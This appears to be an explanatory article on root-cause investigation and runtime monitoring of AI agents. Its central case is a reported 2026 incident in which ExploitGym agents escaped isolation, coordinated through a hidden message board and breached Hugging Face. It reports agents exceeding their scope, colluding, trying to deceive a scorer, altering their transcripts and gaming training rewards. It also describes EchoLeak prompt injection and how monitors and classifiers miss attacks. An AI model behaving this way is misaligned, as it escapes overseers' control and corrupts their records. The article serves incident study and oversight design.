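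| System documentation | The exact version of the model and system, links to public documents, and settings such as random seeds | Training methods, test results and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | What each tool was, its version and what it allowed the agent to do | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For the referral agent, the third row would show that the sign-off system timed out, and the change log would show whether the false approvals began with an update. An investigator could not replay the run reliably without the exact version and settings.

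Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, to show how missing records hinder an investigation. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for its user's request, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. The reasoning traces might have helped, though they would not have been conclusive.

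The records an investigator needs may also have been deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the hospital's supplier also kept logs for 30 days, the log would be gone by the time a patient who waited six weeks for a routine appointment learned of the mistake. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when agents work in settings where incidents are more likely or more serious, which would include referrals. But longer storage increases the risk to privacy, because a complete log of the referral agent also contains a copy of its patients' medical records.

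### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

The agent may have recorded the false approval because it misunderstood what a timeout means, or it may have understood and recorded the approval anyway so that it could finish the referral. These two explanations would call for different repairs.

The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a more alarming hypothetical, in which a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. A model that intended to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

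An investigator can test explanations like these by editing the agent's instructions and replaying the step. The explanations must predict different results for the edit. Adding "Never book without a clinician's approval" would be a poor test, because a firm order might stop both a confused agent and a determined one.

The overseer of the invented agent could make two other edits. One adds a fact, that a timeout means no clinician has seen the request. The other removes a line that tells the agent to finish every referral on the same day. If the agent was confused, the fact should make the difference. If it was under pressure to finish, removing the line should. She replays step 6 with a timeout 20 times for each combination and counts the false approvals:

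| | Same-day target | No target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about timeouts | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Explains what a timeout means | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

These invented results suggest that the agent was confused. Explaining timeouts removes nearly all the false approvals, even with the target in place, and dropping the target changes almost nothing. If the agent had recorded 15 false approvals in the bottom left cell and 1 in the bottom right, we would conclude instead that it knew nobody had approved the score and wrote "approved" when it had a deadline to meet.

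She should also add an irrelevant sentence of the same length in some replays, for the same reason that a sensitivity audit needs neutral edits. The agent might take a pointed remark about timeouts as a sign that somebody is checking how it handles them, and might then behave better whatever the reason for its original mistake. Telling it the same fact less conspicuously, such as in the sign-off system's own error message, would help rule this out.

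If an edit to the instructions succeeds, the hospital has found something it can change, but the failure may also have causes at other levels. For example, if a different model handled timeouts correctly with the original instructions, the first model's training would also be a cause.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 investigators faced the same kind of problem on a far larger scale. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from inside the protected system.

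OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of them found they could leave messages for each other through an internal service that supplied software packages, and some went on to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, the next day linked it to the break-in, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

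OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI over three visits.

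The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files, and roughly 63,000 were messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning trace. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To read them, the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about \$400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

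OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, the last of them at OpenAI's request:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What instructions did they have? | To use only the specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail |
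| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on 8 July, found login credentials on 10 July and attacked on 11 July. Most had stopped by 13 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn about the automated scorer, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
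| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible |

"Wanted" and "recognised" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote and did.

### Answers or the scorer

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the goal of the attack was to steal test solutions.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They therefore needed to deceive the scorer, and they hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

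To check the motive, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
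| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

The two figures, 97 and 89, are close enough that the early accounts were not entirely wrong. Wijk and colleagues say the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might look for another agent's record to see how the scorer had treated it. They did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The sample also came from a single hour, so agents that started the attack may have had other reasons.

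Better evidence is that the agents could already produce any flag, so they had little use for a list of flags. A legitimate solution would still have been useful, because it would have satisfied even a strict scorer, but many agents were already confident that none existed for their task. The investigators made the same argument to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and said that nearly all the agents' effort had gone into persuading the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately.

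The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version did not read transcripts, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out on the first night.

This false expectation was a cause of the attack but would be a poor choice of root cause. If OpenAI had told the agents how the scorer worked, most would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. They would probably have cheated on the test instead, and the company would have recorded high scores for tasks the agents had not done.

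### Impossible tasks and known limits

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness can't be used to break in. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given such tasks. The agent that started the main message board first explored the service for seven hours and concluded that its task was impossible, then posted a request for ideas.

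OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports the link with figures. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

That is a very strong association, although part of it may reflect running time, because an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps exploring if it cannot. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones of similar length would separate the effect of impossibility from that of time.

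Impossible tasks do not explain why the agents broke rules instead of giving up, and confusion about the rules is not a good explanation either. Wijk and colleagues found many traces in which agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and none in which an agent concluded that the attack was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

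Agents shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

One exception was an agent that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering. Such scruples seldom changed what agents did, however. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no way to report.

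### Weaknesses in the evidence

The investigators could read what the main model had written but could not question it or rerun it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either. The investigators therefore could not run the most direct tests of motive, such as telling some agents how the scorer really worked, giving others a solvable task, and comparing how many joined an attack on a copy of Hugging Face's systems. The reported motives are instead inferred from traces and the order of events.

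Some of the records were also unreliable. Because agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to alter them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler alterations.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet the investigators found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs. An investigator needs to know whether a log has been altered, because every method of locating an error assumes that the log records what the agent did.

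Most transcripts were also missing a little material. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

Another weakness was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to explain why the attack happened, even though it had taken part. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' reasons look better than they were. It also made errors that took them some time to catch. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

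Wijk and colleagues corrected at least one misreading after collecting more data. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the board, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments. With the earlier reading, they would have missed one of the main coordinators.

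People, or a model from another company, could partly address the problem with the analyst by classifying a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing Sol's answers. Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, but a person could read the passage where each of 50 agents decided to join.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The company attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also examined training and safeguards, which the outside investigation had excluded.

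The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online, and classes the attack as an attempt to steal them. Keeping solutions away from agents would address that motive, but it would have done little about agents that already had their flags and were trying to deceive the scorer. Removing impossible tasks would help on either account.

OpenAI used models to review the reasoning traces from past training runs. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time. The website gave it no way to set the time, so it took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. Both agents earned a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future.

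This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in which models work together through an official tool. The main model was also in training at a time when agents were already using an improvised message board.

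The evidence is consistent with training having rewarded the behaviour, but also with the model simply becoming more capable, since a more capable agent finds more ways round an obstacle whether or not it has been rewarded for doing so. The main model's 95% share of the participants does not show which explanation is right, because that share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

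**Safeguards.** There were three earlier warnings:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal package service.

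OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests on 7 July. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then appreciate the importance of the message board, and concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. The decision to resume was arguably a root cause, since the agents would not have been running without it. OpenAI is the only source for this part of the account, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

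After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the sparse research set-up with the one customers use could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The customer set-up has instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds, and it uses a different harness (the software that runs the model and its tools).

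This is a real example of testing a cause by editing the prompt, and the effect is very large. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. The report also describes the customer set-up as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, which makes the comparison difficult for others to repeat.

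The agents' original instructions already limited them to one weakness, and many of their traces acknowledged the limit. The agents therefore probably understood their task, but gave too little weight to the limit when it was stated weakly and much more when it was stated firmly. If so, the customer instructions are a useful safeguard, but the underlying disposition remains wherever someone leaves those instructions out, as researchers did here.

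### How independent the investigation was

*METR DFIR Role*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the period under study, assembled the data, provided the computing credits and workplace, had the right to redact the findings and added one of the seven questions. For the first two visits, the investigators had only 285 transcripts, which the company had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The post also objects to using a participant in the incident as the analyst, and points out that policymakers received conclusions but nothing they could replay.

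Most of these facts come from the investigators' own account. They took no payment beyond the credits. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but the investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important without disclosing the removal. They state that it had not. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from reasoning traces, so they paraphrased the others.

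Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

Such an admission is unusual and makes the findings easier to judge. The account is unflattering to OpenAI and contradicts the company's version of the motive. The researchers also obtained the larger set of transcripts by complaining about gaps in the first one. But pressure of this kind would mostly affect what they left out or how strongly they stated their findings, and a reader cannot check either. The acknowledged redactions include some details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which are among the facts a root-cause investigator would most want.

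The narrow scope may limit the investigation more than any redaction does. If investigators cannot consider training or safeguards, they can give an excellent account of what the agents did and still be unable to say what would stop the next group of agents from doing the same.

### METR's proposal for fuller investigations

METR published a proposal for more thorough investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had earlier studied the most capable internal models at four companies and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

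The proposal covers both the behaviour and its origins. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation closely match questions in the proposal. Unlike the proposal, the investigation did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it.

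To answer the full list, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search the training data

To search the training data, the investigators would write a description of the behaviour, such as "the agent uses a shared service to contact other agents without permission", and use a language model to classify which records of training runs match it. The results would show how often the behaviour occurred, when it began and how often it was rewarded. OpenAI's review of past traces was a search of this kind, but the company ran it on its own records, and the investigators' remit did not include checking its claims.

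A search can show that training rewarded a behaviour, but not that the reward caused the later incident. METR suggests testing this by ablation, in which developers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and compare the two versions. In the Hugging Face case, they could leave out every training episode in which an agent benefited from an improvised message board. If the new model still built a board when given an impossible task, those episodes were not necessary for the behaviour.

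A negative result would need careful interpretation, as it would in a replay that corrects only one of two faults. If the legitimate collaboration training was enough to teach the habit by itself, removing the message-board episodes would change nothing, even if they could have taught it too. Causes can also work only in combination. Ezell and colleagues recall an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

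Retraining a leading model many times would be extremely expensive. Researchers could instead repeat only the last part of training or use a smaller model, though a smaller model might never develop the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation is best understood as one of these narrower investigations.

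METR's president, Chris Painter, has since submitted written testimony on agent incidents to the US Senate. METR published the testimony on 30 September 2026.

### Duties to report causes

When investigators need a company's invitation, they can investigate only if the company wants them to. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of AI with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to report serious incidents to the authorities.

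Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft, from 2025, of the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Under that draft, companies that signed the code would report the chain of events that led to an incident and provide a root cause analysis that described the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. At the time, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use.

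The gap matters because an analysis can stop at any of the four levels. For the Hugging Face incident, a company could truthfully report that agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat. That would identify a contributing factor but leave out the rewards in training and the fact that the tests continued after an alert in June. Requiring an analysis to consider each level, and to give evidence for ruling any of them out, would make such an omission harder.

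The draft also called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that had deleted its logs after 30 days could meet that standard with a very sparse account, so companies with a duty to explain incidents also need a duty to keep the records.

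## Using explanations while agents run

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack began work more than two weeks after it ended. An overseer would rather have an explanation in time to prevent harm. But checking an action before it happens delays the agent, and some of the evidence exists only after the action.

| When | What an overseer can do | Delay | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
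| Before an action | Compare the proposed action with the rules, read the model's internal activity, or ask a person to approve | The agent waits for each check | The request, the proposed action and any outside record that authorises it. A probe also needs access to the model |
| During a run | Have a second model read the trace and actions as they appear | None for the agent, but some actions go ahead before the alert | The trace, tool calls and results so far |
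| After a run | Replay steps, test wordings, look for the decisive error and the root cause | Hours to weeks | The full record, the exact versions of the model and tools, and a copy of the surroundings |

The best time to review an agent's action depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. IT Brief Australia reports that the system OpenAI used in early 2026 to monitor its internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. A half-hour delay would do little harm if the hypothetical referral agent had booked the wrong slot, because the hospital could cancel the booking. But if the agent had sent the patient's record to the wrong clinic, the review would come too late.

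Asking a person to approve each action beforehand avoids this problem but uses up their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but Anthropic says people who see many of them stop looking closely at what they approve.

Explanations produced after a run can be the most thorough and take the most computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 replays to find where a single failed run lost its chance of success. A service with 10,000 runs a day would need about 3.3 million replays a day to do this for every run.

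### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a group of hospitals runs the invented referral agent 10,000 times a day, and 0.1% of the runs are unsafe. A monitor catches 90% of the unsafe runs but also flags 1% of the safe ones. With $N$ runs, an unsafe share $\pi$, a catch rate $r$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the number of alerts is

$$A=N\bigl[\pi r+(1-\pi)f\bigr]=10{,}000\,\bigl[0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.01\bigr]\approx109$$

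Only 9 of the 109 alerts are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the hospitals need about 27 hours of review a day, more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. With so many false alerts, the reviewers may start to dismiss them all, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers did.

The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. A monitor that caught every unsafe run would add only one alert a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to 19 alerts and less than five hours of work.

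The review load also depends on whether the 1% applies to runs or to steps. The referral agent has seven steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of safe steps, and its errors at different steps were independent, it would flag $1-0.99^7=6.8\%$ of safe runs. That is about 680 false alarms a day, or 170 hours of review.

The monitor in this example misses one unsafe run a day, and the hospitals would struggle to detect this. If reviewers also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged runs a day, they would find a missed unsafe run about once every 200 days. The hospitals could measure the miss rate much faster by planting known unsafe runs among the ordinary ones.

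Some real monitors raise far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's system covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or around seven a day, and none at the highest level. A team can easily review seven alerts a day, but a low count could mean either that there were few problems or that the monitor missed many.

### What a second check must achieve

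The obvious remedy is to check the flagged runs a second time, more carefully. Suppose the hospitals have four hours a day for human review, enough for 16 alerts. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts, about 8 remain, so reviewers have time for only 8 of the 100 false ones. The second check must therefore dismiss about 92% of the false alerts.

Even then, the two checks together catch only $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of unsafe runs, so about two a day get through instead of one. The second check also has to perform this well on the runs the first check got wrong. A model that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary runs may do much worse on these, especially if it reads the same misleading evidence.

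Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for permission with automatic checks, is a working example. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action it examines, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model re-examines the action and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use, 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

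| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removed 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the unauthorised actions that the filter had caught. If a second look worked equally well for the hospitals, they would have about 13 alerts a day, 8 of them real, and reviewing them would take just over three hours.

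We don't know whether it would do equally well for referrals. The 17% also comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions in which an employee refused permission or somebody flagged the action later. The test therefore leaves out unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to catch.

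A false alarm does less harm here than in the hospital example because it goes first to the agent, which receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach. The system stops and alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If every block went to the user, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions.

### What the checker reads

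Auto mode does not use the agent's explanations. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot influence the classifier towards a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results, because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on the unauthorised actions. In the second look, the classifier writes its own reasoning about whether to allow the action, not about why the agent chose it.

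This is fairly strong evidence that a check can be useful without an explanation of the agent's reasons. Anthropic treats the classifier as a complement to reading traces, since each can catch things the other misses.

The same design would have trouble catching the false approval in the invented run. The classifier's input would include the request for sign-off and the booking, but not the timeout between them. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were similar, in that the classifier identified an action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For the hospitals, the safest solution is to let the checker read the clinician's signature directly from the sign-off system, instead of relying on the agent's notes or on text that an outsider could have written.

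Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also compares auto mode, which uses automatic checks, with manual approval. A model graded the severity of any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. The company concludes that auto mode seems to lead to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits.

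### A sequence for the referral agent

For the invented agent, a workable sequence would be:

1. At every step, ordinary software checks the agent's state against outside records, such as the date of the patient's record and the clinician's signature.
2. Before any action that is hard to undo, a classifier checks whether someone authorised it, even if step 1 found nothing wrong.
3. If either check raises a flag, a second model reads the whole run and prepares an explanation with its evidence.
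4. If the flag survives, a person decides. Meanwhile the hospital holds a provisional slot, so that the patient does not lose their place.
5. Engineers replay confirmed deviations and look for a root cause, starting with those that recur.

Like ATLIS, the layered framework described earlier, this sequence reserves the resource-intensive work for the cases that need it. In the faulty run, the first stage would have been enough to stop the booking.

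The sequence would not explain a run in which every record is current and every signature is real, but the word "anxious" lowers the score. Nothing in that run would raise a flag, so the hospital would still need sensitivity audits.

### Probes that read the model before it acts

A probe could give an earlier warning by reading the model's internal activity just before an action. *Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at the bank Barclays, tests this on the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the risk of the next tool call is low, medium or high.

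The method has four stages:

1. Cut the record of a run just before a decision, so that the probe cannot see what happened next.
2. Average the model's internal activity over the last 32 tokens, at several layers.
3. Pass the averages through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity into a large number of separate features, few of which are active at once.
4. Train a simple classifier on selected features to make the prediction.

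A language model then gives some of the features short names, based on the texts that activate them most strongly. The data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection of tool-calling agent runs, with a separate set held back for testing.

| Held-out accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? Named features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Is a tool needed? Raw activity | 81.8% | 81.0% |
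| How risky is the call? Named features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| How risky is the call? Raw activity | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The risk figures overstate how well the probes work, because most calls in the test were low risk. A probe that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma. The GPT-OSS probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls using named features.

When the researchers ran GPT-OSS on the held-out tasks, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the tool probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. But the probe also predicted a need for a tool in 23% of the steps that required none. A service with 10,000 such steps a day could get 2,300 false warnings.

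The probe may have detected a type of task, so its predictions do not establish that the model recognised the need for a tool and then failed to act on it. Its strongest features for GPT-OSS have names such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", and tasks full of numbers may call for tools more often. The researchers removed the top ten features on ten test steps and reversed four of the probe's predictions, which shows that the probe relies on those features. They did not change the model's activity while it was acting, and they acknowledge that the test does not establish what controls the agent.

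Named features are supposed to make up for their lower accuracy by helping people audit an agent and find root causes. The paper rates its own method "high" for audit utility but reports no experiment in which anyone used the features to diagnose an error. An engineer who learned that the feature "numbers and numerical data" had triggered a warning would not know which number was wrong or which tool the agent should have called.

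Some of the risk features have more promising names, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", but these names describe topics, and a step can involve passwords without being dangerous. In one example from a second benchmark, the probe rated all five steps of a share-trading task as high risk, including two that only looked up information. The researchers had assigned the risk levels using keywords, so the probe may have learned the vocabulary of risky tools.

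Neither probe would have helped much in the invented run, because the agent called the right tools at steps 2 and 6 and the problem was in what they returned. The planted-fault trial suggested earlier for ATLIS would also show whether named features help engineers diagnose errors.

### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught the attack?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training and testing. It claims that if the current monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

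The company's own timeline makes this possible:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 77 |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First message on the new board | 61 |
| 9 July, 08:46 | Agents begin relaying requests to any outside site | 44 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials | 19 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals internal data | 0 |

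An alert on any of the first three events, but not on the stolen credentials, would have left more than a day to respond. OpenAI does not specify which event the monitor would have caught.

OpenAI's findings also support the claim. The agents wrote very openly in their traces about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that reads traces should be good at detecting these attempts. In preliminary tests, a separate system that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

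However, OpenAI also says that it improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A monitor should be good at recognising an attack that its developers have already studied. The company gives no false alarm rate for the claim either. Because these agents were supposed to be breaking into software, a monitor that flagged every mention of an exploit would have caught the attack, but it would also have flagged nearly every legitimate run of the test.

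Someone would also have had to act on an alert. The alert of 27 June, described earlier, did not stop the test. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. Either change might have altered the outcome in June if the monitor had rated the alert as severe.

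OpenAI could test the claim with the transcripts it already has, even though it has locked away the main model:

1. Fix the monitor's version, instructions and alert threshold.
2. Run it in time order on all the tests and training from June and July, including the harmless runs.
3. Count the false alarms that staff would have received before the first relevant alert.
4. Mix the alerts with others and give them to responders who do not know which ones preceded the attack.
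5. Repeat the exercise on incidents that played no part in the monitor's development.

The last step matters most for future incidents. Newer models may write less in their traces, as GPT-6 Astra does, so a monitor that passed a test on July's transcripts could still miss a similar attack by a later model.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In every sequence of checks, a person eventually has to review some cases. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI, with 12 participants in each. Magentic-UI shows its plan and actions, along with summaries and screenshots.

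In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. They and the agent got the result wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the basket held three items. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

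The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements, which they also liked best. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process had been reasonable. An account of the process can therefore reassure people about a result they should have checked.

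For the third study, the researchers built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
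| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were much more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and the size of the effect on confidence is also uncertain.

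The time saved is still useful. If a better display cut the review of each alert from 15 minutes to 10, the hospitals' 27 hours of review would fall to 18. But reviewers' greater confidence when they miss errors is a serious problem, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, a 2026 study with 16 participants, compares an interface for inspecting and correcting an agent's actions with an agent that edits the spreadsheet directly and then summarises its changes. Although 69% of participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand, half said they would follow its statistical recommendation over their own hunch. Habits like these could affect the results as much as the interface does.

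Studies also differ on whether more trust is a good outcome. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) predicts that explanations will help people recognise why an agent failed and will also raise their trust in it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) treats trust as a possible harm and measures it by randomly assigning people to one of five conditions. Trust is useful only when the agent deserves it, so researchers need to measure separately how often people accept wrong actions and how often they reject right ones.

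The hospitals could test the referral agent's explanations by giving clinicians a set of proposed bookings with known faults and showing explanations to a random half of the clinicians. If the clinicians who saw explanations approved more of the faulty bookings, the hospitals should leave explanations off the approval screen, even if clinicians liked them.

### Evidence from hospitals and a hydrogen plant

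The literature on healthcare agents with built-in explanations is growing, but it contains very little evidence from practice. For *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in November 2025 and found 1,102 records, nine of which met their criteria. Five described proofs of concept and four used existing data to test a system. None reported a prospective deployment with patients.

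All nine systems explained their output in text, usually as a list of steps, and most linked it to guidelines or research papers. Only two also described their behavior across many cases. A hospital would learn little from the other seven about whether "anxious" lowers scores in general.

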